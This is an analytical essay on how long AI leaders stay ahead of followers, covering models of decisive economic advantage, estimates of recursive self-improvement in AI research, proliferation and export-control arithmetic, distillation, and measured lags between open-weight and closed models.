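The run counts in the first two rows are the published percentages applied to the 500 runs in each of eight settings. In the second row, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's after 20 years, so a gap that tends to grow doesn't necessarily become large. In Sytsma's shorter account, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a 100-fold gap is about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

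The 51% depends on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so it is not a forecast. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which gave about five-eighths of the runs an intelligence explosion. Of those roughly 2,500 runs, 78% reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. If the chance of an intelligence explosion were 10% and everything else stayed the same, the 51% would fall to about 13%.

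Sytsma based the upper end of the range for λx on Eth and Davidson's rate of software progress. He assumed that automation would make it four times as fast, that half of the gain mattered for the wider economy, and that a quarter of it stayed with the leader. This gives 0.53, which he rounded down. But 0.53 is the amount a faster leader would add to the gap each year, whereas λx in the equation is the gap's percentage growth rate. A constant speed advantage would add the same amount to the gap every year, but with a positive λx the gap grows by more each year.

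The lower end of the range for λx seems to assume slow copying. At −0.30, the follower closes about a quarter of the technology gap in a year, while the diffusion rate in Gan's fitted model of American and Chinese AI implies nearly three-quarters. The two rates measure different things, since Sytsma's technology gap covers a whole economy's use of AI and not only its best models. Still, a λx as negative as Gan's rate would make the two slower routes to dominance much harder. Sytsma adds that if followers copied faster when they were further behind, the gap would grow very large but not endlessly.

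In the model, the follower also responds once the leader's income is five times its own. A strong policy of denying the leader hardware and slowing its research prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of those with one. Weaker policies also did much better without an explosion. A follower would therefore need to know early whether it faced an intelligence explosion.

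### How far automated research has got

AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. The company's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff went from copying short snippets out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a news article about Anthropic's figures, its model Claude wrote 80% of the company's code in 2026, up from less than 5% before the preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The amount of code per person rose about eightfold.

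Neither number measures how fast the research went. A team can write eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, especially if it spends most of its time waiting for experiments or deciding which ones to run. OpenAI's chart of agent spending has the same limitation, since it doesn't measure what researchers got from the agents.

A test by METR comes closer to research itself. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 successive improvements have made training 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that a 1% improvement took people roughly 16 hours, worth about $2,500, though METR considers this estimate very uncertain. People spent most of that time on ideas that failed. METR then had six AI agents, each running a different model, try independently to improve on the March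 2026 record, with up to $10,000 each to spend. The agents have made only small contributions so far. The starting point was already highly optimised, so the test may understate how much agents help with newer problems.

The September 2026 version of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the most direct estimate of how close the feedback is to sustaining itself. Tom Cunningham and eight other economists separate two loops. In the first, existing methods affect how hard it is to find new ones. In the second, better methods make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better methods. The strength of the second loop is the product of two elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in an input. Acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1. In Forethought's equation, the first loop's strength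 is 1 − β and the second's is λα, so the sum passes 1 exactly when r does.

The evidence suggests that the first loop alone is too weak for a leader to pull away. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, its strength is well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more research. Studies of past progress in software and AI algorithms find the same. Acceleration therefore depends on how much AI itself adds.

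Cunningham and colleagues express this as the gain in research productivity for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The threshold is 15%, and their rough estimate since the arrival of coding agents is 9%. Over 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, 9% a point doubles research productivity, while 15% would triple it. On this estimate, AI makes research faster, but progress would not keep accelerating unless inputs such as compute and staff grew.

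The estimate depends on reports of how much faster engineers work with AI, which are hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues also see signs that the return is rising. In a note on the July version of the paper, METR (2026) described the calibration as a very loose first draft. Cunningham and Whitfill wrote there that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They considered several reasons it might fizzle out, including shortages of data and compute, but did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them.

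AI systems might also become very good at optimising AI training without improving as quickly at other economically valuable work. A leader could then pull far ahead on research benchmarks while its products stayed close to its rivals'. Sytsma's routes to dominance would then be weaker, because they depend on turning better technology into income.

For now, followers also get part of any speed-up, because the leading companies sell their coding agents. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Estimating how long a lead lasts would also require knowing how many months each company uses a new model internally before selling it.

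## Many followers, and policies that raise their costs

A government that wants to keep a dangerous capability away from terrorists or hostile states has to worry about every actor that could acquire it, not only the nearest follower. Some harms begin at a fixed capability threshold, such as guiding a novice through key steps towards a biological weapon. Fogelson and colleagues warn that many developers with small budgets may eventually cross such a threshold. How quickly their number grows depends on how budgets are distributed among developers.

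### How the number of followers grows

As an illustration that comes from no source, suppose that the number of actors able to spend at least x dollars falls as x^(−k). A large k means that many actors have budgets only slightly below the leader's, and a small k means that budgets are spread widely. After t years, the number of actors that can afford a capability that first cost L is proportional to

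(L / g^t)^(−k) = L^(−k) × g^(kt)

so it grows by a factor of g^k a year. With k = 1 and g = 10, ten times as many actors can afford the capability each year. The table starts with five actors that can spend $1 billion.

| Years after the leader | Cost of the capability | Actors, k = 0.5 | Actors, k = 1 | Actors, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | $100 million | 16 | 50 | 500 |
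| 2 | $10 million | 50 | 500 | 50,000 |
| 3 | $1 million | 158 | 5,000 | 5 million |

In the middle column, the number of actors doubles every 3.6 months. Doubling k has the same effect as squaring g, so a forecast of how many actors will have a capability needs a good estimate of both. The value k = 1 is a convenient assumption, and no such pattern can continue for long. The last entry in the table would require 5 million organisations with $1 million and the skills to train a model, and there are surely not that many.

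The same illustration shows how quickly a release or leak becomes likely. Suppose each actor that can afford the capability has an independent 1% chance of publishing or leaking it. The chance that at least one does is 5% with five actors, 40% with 50, and 99% with 500. In the middle column, a release or leak therefore goes from unlikely to almost certain in two years.

### Private demand and tolerated access

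Some actors that can afford a capability don't want it, so Sytsma's counterproliferation framework tracks private demand, meaning the actors for whom the capability is worth more than it costs. A regime that tries to keep the capability from untrustworthy actors tolerates only a certain amount of access. As the cost falls, demand grows beyond that amount and the regime has to block the excess, so its controls can weaken without any change in policy.

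The regime fails if it can no longer sustain the burden of enforcement. Sytsma does not treat this failure as inevitable, because it requires several conditions to hold at once and policy can influence most of them.

Extending the illustration, which is not Sytsma's own model, shows how long enforcement can last. Let k = 1 and g = 10, and suppose that every actor that can afford the capability wants it. The regime tolerates the original five actors and has to monitor all the others, who number 45 after one year, 495 after two and 4,995 after three. If it can pay to monitor 500, it holds for two years. Doubling its budget adds only 3.6 months, and the budget would have to grow tenfold every year for the regime to hold indefinitely.

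Now suppose monitoring gets cheaper per actor as the number of actors rises, so that the total cost grows with the square root of that number. The budget that paid for 500 actors now covers 250,000, and the regime holds for 4.7 years. Doubling the budget adds 7 months. Sytsma likewise recommends investing in enforcement whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises.

Inspecting chips may be a method of this kind, because its cost depends on the number of chips, not the number of people who want them. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes that private auditors check where exported chips end up. It estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year per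 million chips, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase value.

That estimate assumes that inspectors visit the sites with the most chips more often, but falling training costs make small sites matter more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international agreements on AI, considers rules that apply above a threshold of computing capacity. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a dangerous capability requires, so the threshold has to fall to keep covering that capability. The survey's analysis suggests that finding hidden chips is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the threshold falls.

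The speed at which compute requirements fall makes a large difference. In October 2023 the American government began to require reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Scharre expected better algorithms to let a run of 10^24 FLOP match such a model by 2028. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls 20-fold a year, as in the MIRI analysis, the same 100-fold reduction takes about 18 months. Scharre noted that the threshold might have to come down if models trained with 10^26 FLOP turned out to be dangerous, but that their spread might not be a problem if they were harmless or society had time to protect itself.

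### Export controls as a cost multiplier

A government can also make the capability more expensive for followers. Suppose a policy multiplies every follower's cost by m. The spending ratio rises from R to mR, and the lag becomes

T = (ln R + ln m) / ln g

The policy therefore adds ln m / ln g years to a follower's wait. This delay does not depend on R, so rich and poor followers wait the same extra time. In the illustration with k = 1 and g = 10, a tenfold penalty cuts the number of actors that can afford the capability to a tenth. That number still grows tenfold a year, so after one year it reaches the level it would have had at the start without the penalty.

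American export controls on advanced chips are the main example. The Commerce Department introduced them in October 2022 and tightened them a year later, and officials said they expected the performance limit to stay in place as chips improved. To get his tenfold penalty for 2027, Scharre assumed that a Chinese developer could use nothing better than Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, while everyone else's chips delivered twice as much computing per dollar every 2.1 years. The cost penalty in a given year is then

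m = 2^((year − 2020) / 2.1)

This gives about 2 in 2022, 4 in 2024, 5 in 2025 and 10 in 2027, which matches his figures.

The delay follows from his rate for algorithms, one halving of the compute requirement every 0.7 years. The penalty takes exactly three times as long to double, so a developer with the leader's budget but only old chips is behind by

delay = (year − 2020) / 3

A model that reaches the frontier in 2027 is out of its reach for 2.3 years. Scharre's "two to three years" corresponds to frontier models from 2026 to 2029.

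His figure of a 1,000-fold fall in cost over five years is rounded up generously. Hardware improves about 5-fold in that time and algorithms about 140-fold, which together cut the cost about 740-fold. In his example, which is close to that, a $1.5 billion model from 2026 costs $2 million to match in 2031. A developer that gets only the gains from algorithms needs about seven years for a 1,000-fold fall.

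All these delays are shorter under the newer estimates of how fast the compute requirement falls. The table keeps Scharre's penalty and changes only the rate of algorithmic progress.

| Yearly fall in training compute | Delay for a 2027 frontier model | Delay for a 2030 frontier model | Delay added by each further year of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold (Scharre) | 28 months | 40 months | 4 months |
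| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 15 months | 22 months | 2.2 months |
| 20-fold (MIRI, overall view) | 9 months | 13 months | 1.3 months |
| 57-fold (MIRI, weighted average) | 7 months | 10 months | 1 month |

At the 20-fold rate, the tenfold penalty in 2027 delays followers by nine months instead of more than two years. A two-year delay requires a penalty of g², which is about 7-fold at Scharre's rate for algorithms and 400-fold at the 20-fold rate. Toner argues that nonproliferation is the wrong way to think about AI misuse, especially over periods longer than a couple of years.

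The controls delay a follower with a smaller budget by more than the table shows, because it also has to wait for costs to fall, and under the controls it no longer benefits from cheaper chips while it waits. With a tenth of the leader's budget and Scharre's rates, it would need 21 months without controls and 56 with them, so the controls add 35 months instead of 28. At the 20-fold rate, they add about 10 months.

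Scharre's penalty is an upper bound on the extra cost of computing. He noted that Chinese developers could smuggle chips, rent them from cloud providers or use domestic ones, and that Nvidia had sold Chinese companies about 100,000 slightly weaker chips before the U.S. government banned them too. But he expected his method to understate the difficulty of training on large numbers of old chips.

### When a penalty grows

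A policy that multiplies a follower's costs by a constant factor delays it by a fixed time, because the cost of the capability keeps falling at the same rate as before. Suppose a Chinese developer can always buy chips that are two years behind the best. It pays about 1.9 times as much for the same amount of computing, but its chips improve as fast as everyone else's. At Scharre's rates, the delay is six months both for a model in 2027 and for one in 2035.

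Scharre's penalty does more because it grows. If a policy multiplies the follower's cost by a further factor p each year, the cost of the capability falls only g/p-fold a year, and a follower that faces no other penalty at the start has a lag of

T = ln R / (ln g − ln p)

If a follower is denied all new chips, p equals the yearly improvement in chips, 1.39. This reduces Scharre's combined rate of decline from 3.7 to 2.7. A permanent barrier would require p to be at least as large as g, so that the follower's cost never fell. Chip controls alone can't do this while algorithms improve, because the penalty grows only as fast as the best chips improve.

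Keeping better algorithms from the follower could lengthen the delay further. If Chinese developers benefited from only every second halving of the compute requirement, the 28-month delay in 2027 would become 56 months. The extra delay would last only as long as the methods stayed secret.

The penalty may also stop growing by itself. Scharre considered a scenario in which chips improve more slowly from 2027 and not at all after 2035, which leaves them about as good as if progress had stopped abruptly in 2031. The penalty would then level off at about 38-fold and the delay at 3.7 years, or 15 months at the 20-fold rate. After that, better Chinese chips would reduce the penalty, since the best chips would no longer be improving.

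All these delays depend on the policy staying in force. If a government lifts a control, the follower's costs drop immediately and the rest of the delay disappears. In June 2026, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Anthropic suspended access to its Fable and Mythos models to comply with a Commerce Department directive. It restored access on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions. That directive concerned the use of finished models, not training costs, but chip controls also depend on political decisions.

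### Followers that the policy barely delays

A cost multiplier affects followers differently because some want the capability more than others and they have different ways of getting it. Sytsma finds that raising costs changes the decisions of actors for whom the capability is barely worth its price. Suppose that distilling a leader's model costs a company $5 million and saves it $100 million of research. If countermeasures made distillation ten times as expensive, the company would still be $50 million better off. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distill, even if they substantially raise the cost or lower the quality of the resulting models.

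Users can also switch to another source. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models the choice between channels that society can monitor, such as a company's service, and channels it can't. Raising the cost of one channel can steer users as intended, change little, or increase uncontrolled spread. Suppose, for illustration, that a business pays $10 for a task on a monitored service and would pay $12 to run an open-weight model itself. A rule that adds $1 to the service's price wouldn't change its choice, but one that adds $3 would make it switch to the open-weight model.

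Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, applies this reasoning to a laboratory that must decide whether to publish a model. If it doesn't, state agencies and organised criminals may still steal the weights, distil the model or use a foreign equivalent. Many defenders, such as volunteers who maintain widely used software, can't. The model gives each group a constant chance per unit of time of obtaining an adequate substitute, so the probability of having one after t years is

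1 − e^(−λt)

where λ is the group's rate of acquisition and 1/λ is its average wait. Commey's baseline uses 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After a year, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute. Publishing the model at the start would therefore have added more to the defenders' access, if it is equally useful to both groups.

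These rates are assumptions, and the conclusion reverses if defenders find substitutes faster. Commey also doesn't claim that publishing is better overall. Opportunistic attackers with few resources have almost no substitutes, so publication gives them nearly the full benefit of the model, and nobody can recall a published model. So restriction might still be right, even if it delays the most capable attackers less than it delays defenders.

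The rates for the different routes to a substitute add up, so blocking one route can achieve less than it seems to. If, for illustration, the attackers' rate of 0.95 consisted of 0.40 for foreign releases, 0.35 for distillation and 0.20 for theft, stopping distillation completely would lengthen their average wait from 13 months to 20. Export controls have a similar weakness when a developer outside their reach publishes a comparable model. If the controls instead leave that model's would-be publisher short of chips, they delay everyone who would have used the model, including defenders. Scharre thought controls on compute would work better alongside controls on certain trained models.

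A laboratory can also give defenders the model first and publish it after a fixed time τ. This gives them a head start only if they have put protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the release. If they finish at a rate μ, Commey's assumptions imply that the probability of this is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the attackers' rate. Suppose defenders need six months on average, so μ = 2. With λ at 0.95, a six-month window succeeds 52% of the time, and even an unlimited one succeeds only 68% of the time. If defenders needed three months on average, a six-month window would succeed 74% of the time. Helping them to deploy twice as fast is therefore worth more in this example than keeping the model private forever.

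Sytsma would use the time gained from controls for similar work, developing safeguards and defences that act after a model has spread. He singles out the inputs needed to turn a capability into harm, which for a biological weapon might be materials and laboratory equipment. These may stay scarce, and governments may still be able to control them, after the models become cheap.

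## Comparing the models with measured lags

The bound gives a lag from a spending ratio and the rate g at which costs decline. Several organisations now measure the lag itself by testing followers' models and finding when the leaders' models were equally good. Solving the formula for g gives the rate of decline that a measured lag would require, and comparing that rate with direct estimates of g shows whether it is believable.

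### How far behind the followers are

The four-month lag that Epoch AI found for open-weight models is an average over the days from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It tested significance by recalculating its index many times from resampled benchmark scores. An open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these samples, so a model that was probably somewhat worse could still count.

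The lag also grows every day until someone releases a better open model. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the Epoch index when it came out in April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier, scores 153.5, so on raw scores Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind on its first day.

Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025. The rise to four months is weak evidence that open models are falling behind, because using a stricter test adds two months to the lag. The lag also varied widely between models. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses the coding benchmark WeirdML, finds that Meta's Llama 3 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

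The UK government's AI Security Institute measured the lag of open-weight models on cyber tasks in July 2026, using two kinds of test (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In simulated networks, where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The institute gives the network tests less weight because it has few of them. Through most of 2025, it had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

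The institute warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The six-to-seven-month cyber lag that Epoch AI reported in October suggests that open models hadn't repeated them quickly, although it comes from different tests.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), the American counterpart of UK AISI, also found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were similar to Opus 4.6's. Its overall abilities were closer to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which puts the general lag at six months. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older.

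Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so measurements of the open-model lag and the Chinese lag now cover many of the same companies. Epoch AI's average lag for Chinese models since 2023 is seven months. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the lag at six and a half months, and ChinaTalk put it at six to seven. The nine-month lag that Tom's Hardware reported in November is a projection of what might happen under tighter controls.

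*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet China Daily, reports that the performance gap had shrunk to about 3%, the lowest on record. Converting this capability gap into a time lag would require a figure for how quickly the leaders' scores were rising.

### The rate of decline that a lag implies

With a follower's budget growing f-fold a year, the bound was (g × f)^T = R, with T in years. If T is in months, the combined yearly rate is

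g × f = R^(12/T)

R is the spending ratio on the day the leader reached the capability. If both budgets grow at the same rate, R is the same for every new capability, so one average lag can represent all of them.

The table gives the combined rate for several measured lags.

| Lag | What it describes | R = 3 | R = 10 | R = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Open against closed models, 2023–2025 | 81 | 10,000 | 66,000 |
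| 4 months | Open against closed models, early 2026 | 27 | 1,000 | 4,100 |
| 6 months | The same, with the stricter test | 9 | 100 | 260 |
| 7 months | Chinese against American models, since 2023 | 7 | 52 | 120 |
| 9 months | The same, with two months added for unreleased American models | 4 | 22 | 40 |

At R = 10, the choice between Epoch AI's lenient and strict tests changes the implied rate tenfold.

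Most direct estimates of the yearly fall in training compute since 2025 lie between 6-fold and 20-fold. If the follower's compute quadruples every year, as Gan assumes, the combined rate should be between 24 and 80. A four-month lag then requires a compute ratio of about 3 or 4, a seven-month lag 6 to 13, and a nine-month lag 11 to 27.

The required ratio also depends on how fast the follower's training compute grows. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) and 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5 thirteen months later, an increase of 1.7-fold a year. If that rate is typical, a seven-month lag requires a ratio of only 4 to 8.

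### How much less the followers spend

Estimates of R depend on the developers and costs compared. The estimates above range from Parrack's 3.5, for two individual laboratories, to the Institute for Progress's 16. Epoch AI's comparison of Anthropic with MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined gives a ratio over 10, so the ratio of Anthropic to the smaller of the two was over 20.

Revenue gives a cruder comparison. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to 80,000 Hours. The average American company in this comparison therefore earns about 30 times as much as the average Chinese one. The ratio of spending is probably smaller, because a company like Alibaba can pay for AI out of its other businesses.

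For a seven-month lag, ratios from 3.5 to 30 imply combined rates from about 9 to 340. If the follower's compute quadruples every year, g is between 2 and 85, a range that includes nearly every published estimate.

Final training runs allow a more direct test. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 11 times as much as Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 came out 5.7 months later and scored 1.8 points lower, which is within the margin of error. Because this ratio uses the compute Moonshot AI actually spent on the run, it already includes any growth in the company's budget, so the calculation gives g alone:

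g = 11.4^(12/5.7) ≈ 170

That is far above even MIRI's headline figure. But Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative, and if the true value were half that estimate, g would be about 40. The choice of leader affects g even more. Grok 4, which xAI released a month before GPT-5, scored slightly below Kimi K2.5 and took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. With Grok 4 as the leader, g would be about 3,000.

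An older pair of models gives a much lower rate. DeepSeek-V3 used about a sixth of GPT-4's compute and came out 21 months later, which implies a 2.8-fold fall per year. It also scored 7 points higher than GPT-4, so the true rate was faster, but no plausible correction would bring it near Kimi K2.5's 170-fold. The Kimi K2.5 figure is based on an 11-fold fall over less than six months, and the formula converts this to a yearly rate by assuming that the fall continues at the same pace for the rest of the year.

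### When the implied rate is too high

A four-month lag with a ratio of ten requires a combined rate of 1,000-fold per year, far more than the direct estimates support. Either the lag or the ratio must be wrong, or something other than spending helps the follower.

Followers may have more compute than the ratio suggests. With Parrack's ratio of 3.5 between laboratories, a four-month lag implies a combined rate of 43, which is quite ordinary. The newest followers also train very large models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4, and scaling01 cites estimates of close to 3 trillion for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Size isn't the same as training compute, but a 16-fold difference in final-run compute seems unlikely between models this similar in size. This explanation works less well for the models of 2025, because the estimated compute of their final runs differed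 by a factor of about ten.

Distillation would make a follower's own spending a poor guide to what it can achieve. Toner (2026) testified to the U.S. Senate that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic had disclosed came from over 24,000 accounts. ChinaTalk reported that a campaign by Alibaba reached 151 million exchanges in September. These counts measure the companies' effort, but not how much their models improved.

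Copying can distort the backward calculation. In the Institute for Progress estimate, distillation halves a 13-month lag. Halving a lag squares the implied rate, so someone who knew only the shorter lag would infer a combined rate of about 170 instead of 13. Distillation can also count as extra compute. At a rate of 13, a lag of 6.5 months corresponds to a ratio of 4, so distillation is equivalent to about a fourfold increase in the follower's compute.

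That estimate fits Epoch AI's tentative guess that distillation narrows a tenfold gap several-fold. But both estimates draw on experiments that distilled DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. In those experiments, the saving in pre-training compute was several-fold on GPQA Diamond and several orders of magnitude on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, so the average depends heavily on which skills it includes.

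Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argues the opposite, that distillation contributed at most a relatively small part of Kimi K3's ability and that Moonshot AI mainly did well at scaling up data, algorithms and training environments. Epoch AI also doubts that distillation is the full explanation, because learning to reason across many settings usually requires developers to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning.

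Anthropic, which sells the models that followers distil, argues that closing loopholes in export controls and stopping distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The lower end is close to the Institute for Progress's 13 months without distillation. A 24-month lead at a ratio of 16 would require the combined rate to fall from 13 to 4. If a factor of 4 in the 13 comes from the follower's growing compute, stopping distillation isn't enough, and that growth would also have to slow to about 1.2-fold a year. That would take far tighter controls than today's and little progress by Chinese chipmakers.

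Published weights and recipes also help followers. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months, sometimes with several times less compute. Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and, speculatively, 4 × 10^25 for o1. If the two were equally capable, and if DeepSeek needed the four months since o1-preview, the required compute fell 10-fold in four months, or 1,000-fold per year. But learning to train reasoning models was a one-time discovery, so it can't support a rate that continues year after year.

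Epoch AI also found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so published methods do not save followers most of the research. The direct estimates of g already include much of the effect of copying, because the developers of Scher's cheapest models were also free to copy and distil. Copying is therefore a better explanation for a high g than for lags shorter than even a high g predicts.

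The cyber tests show little evidence that followers are matching leaders by running weaker models for longer. On tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI calculated that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures may not reflect the compute used, because they are based on prices and the institute ran the open models on other providers' hardware. In contrast to the cyber results, scaling01 notes that Kimi K3 generally reasons less efficiently than the American models.

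### Flattering tests and unreleased models

A lag can look much shorter when the follower chooses the benchmarks. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI tested the model on benchmarks it had fixed in advance, including some that aren't public, and found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. With a ratio of ten, a two-month lag implies a combined rate of a million per year, and an eight-month lag implies 32.

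The individual scores show where the difference comes from. On GPQA Diamond, a public test, V4 Pro got 90% and Opus 4.6 got 91%. On PortBench, a private test of translating software between programming languages, V4 Pro got 44% and Opus 4.6 got 60%.

*How far behind are open models?* similarly finds, from different data, that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling the lag reduces the implied rate to its square root, so correcting a lag from four months to eight lowers the rate from 1,000 to 32. Private tests can overstate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions secret may run open models through outside providers that serve the models badly.

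The same problem affects claims that a lead has collapsed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) treated its benchmark scores, which were not mainly about cyber, as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model performed significantly below the newest frontier models at tasks such as developing exploits. In one of the tests, which used 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 could not reach the hardest levels, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

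High scores don't guarantee a useful product either. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. Judged by useful work, the four-month lag measured in early 2025 was too short, and the lag measured in 2026 is more believable.

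A lead can also look smaller than it is when leaders keep their best models private. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. Chinese laboratories seem to release their models sooner after finishing them, and ChinaTalk adds two months to the lag for this reason. With a ratio of ten, increasing the lag from seven months to nine lowers the implied combined rate from 52 to 22, which is slightly below the range the direct estimates suggest.

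Corrections for private tests and unreleased models both lengthen the lag, which removes much of the mismatch without assuming distillation. The corrections overlap with each other and with the stricter matching test, so adding all of them to the same four months would count some of the difference twice.

### Why a lag alone can't reveal the rate

A measured lag gives T in the formula, but many pairs of R and g × f produce the same T. A seven-month lag is compatible with a threefold ratio and a combined rate of 7, or with a 16-fold ratio and a combined rate of 120. A short lag could therefore mean that costs fall quickly or that the follower was never far behind in spending.

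The same problem arises with the late-2026 chip rules and defences against distillation. Suppose the ratio was 10 and the lag was 6.5 months, which implies a combined rate of 70. If the lag now grows to nine months, the chip rules may have raised the ratio to 24, or the defences may have cut the combined rate to 22.

The direct estimates of g can't fully settle the matter, because they aren't independent of the measured lags. Scher's lines and Epoch AI's lag both start from benchmark scores and release dates, and many of the same Chinese models appear in both. If public tests overstate those models' abilities, g will look too high and the lag too short, and the two figures will seem to confirm each other.

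Two followers would give better evidence than one. If A and B are chasing the same leader, and A has a larger budget, the difference between their lags in months is

T_B − T_A = 12 × ln(F_A / F_B) / ln(g × f)

If follower B has a third of follower A's budget and reaches the same capability four months later, the combined rate is 27 per year, whatever the leader spent. The comparison only works if both followers learn equally from the leader and put similar shares of their budgets into training. It also requires knowing what they spent, and Epoch AI says it doesn't have enough data on companies' total compute to compare budgets over time.
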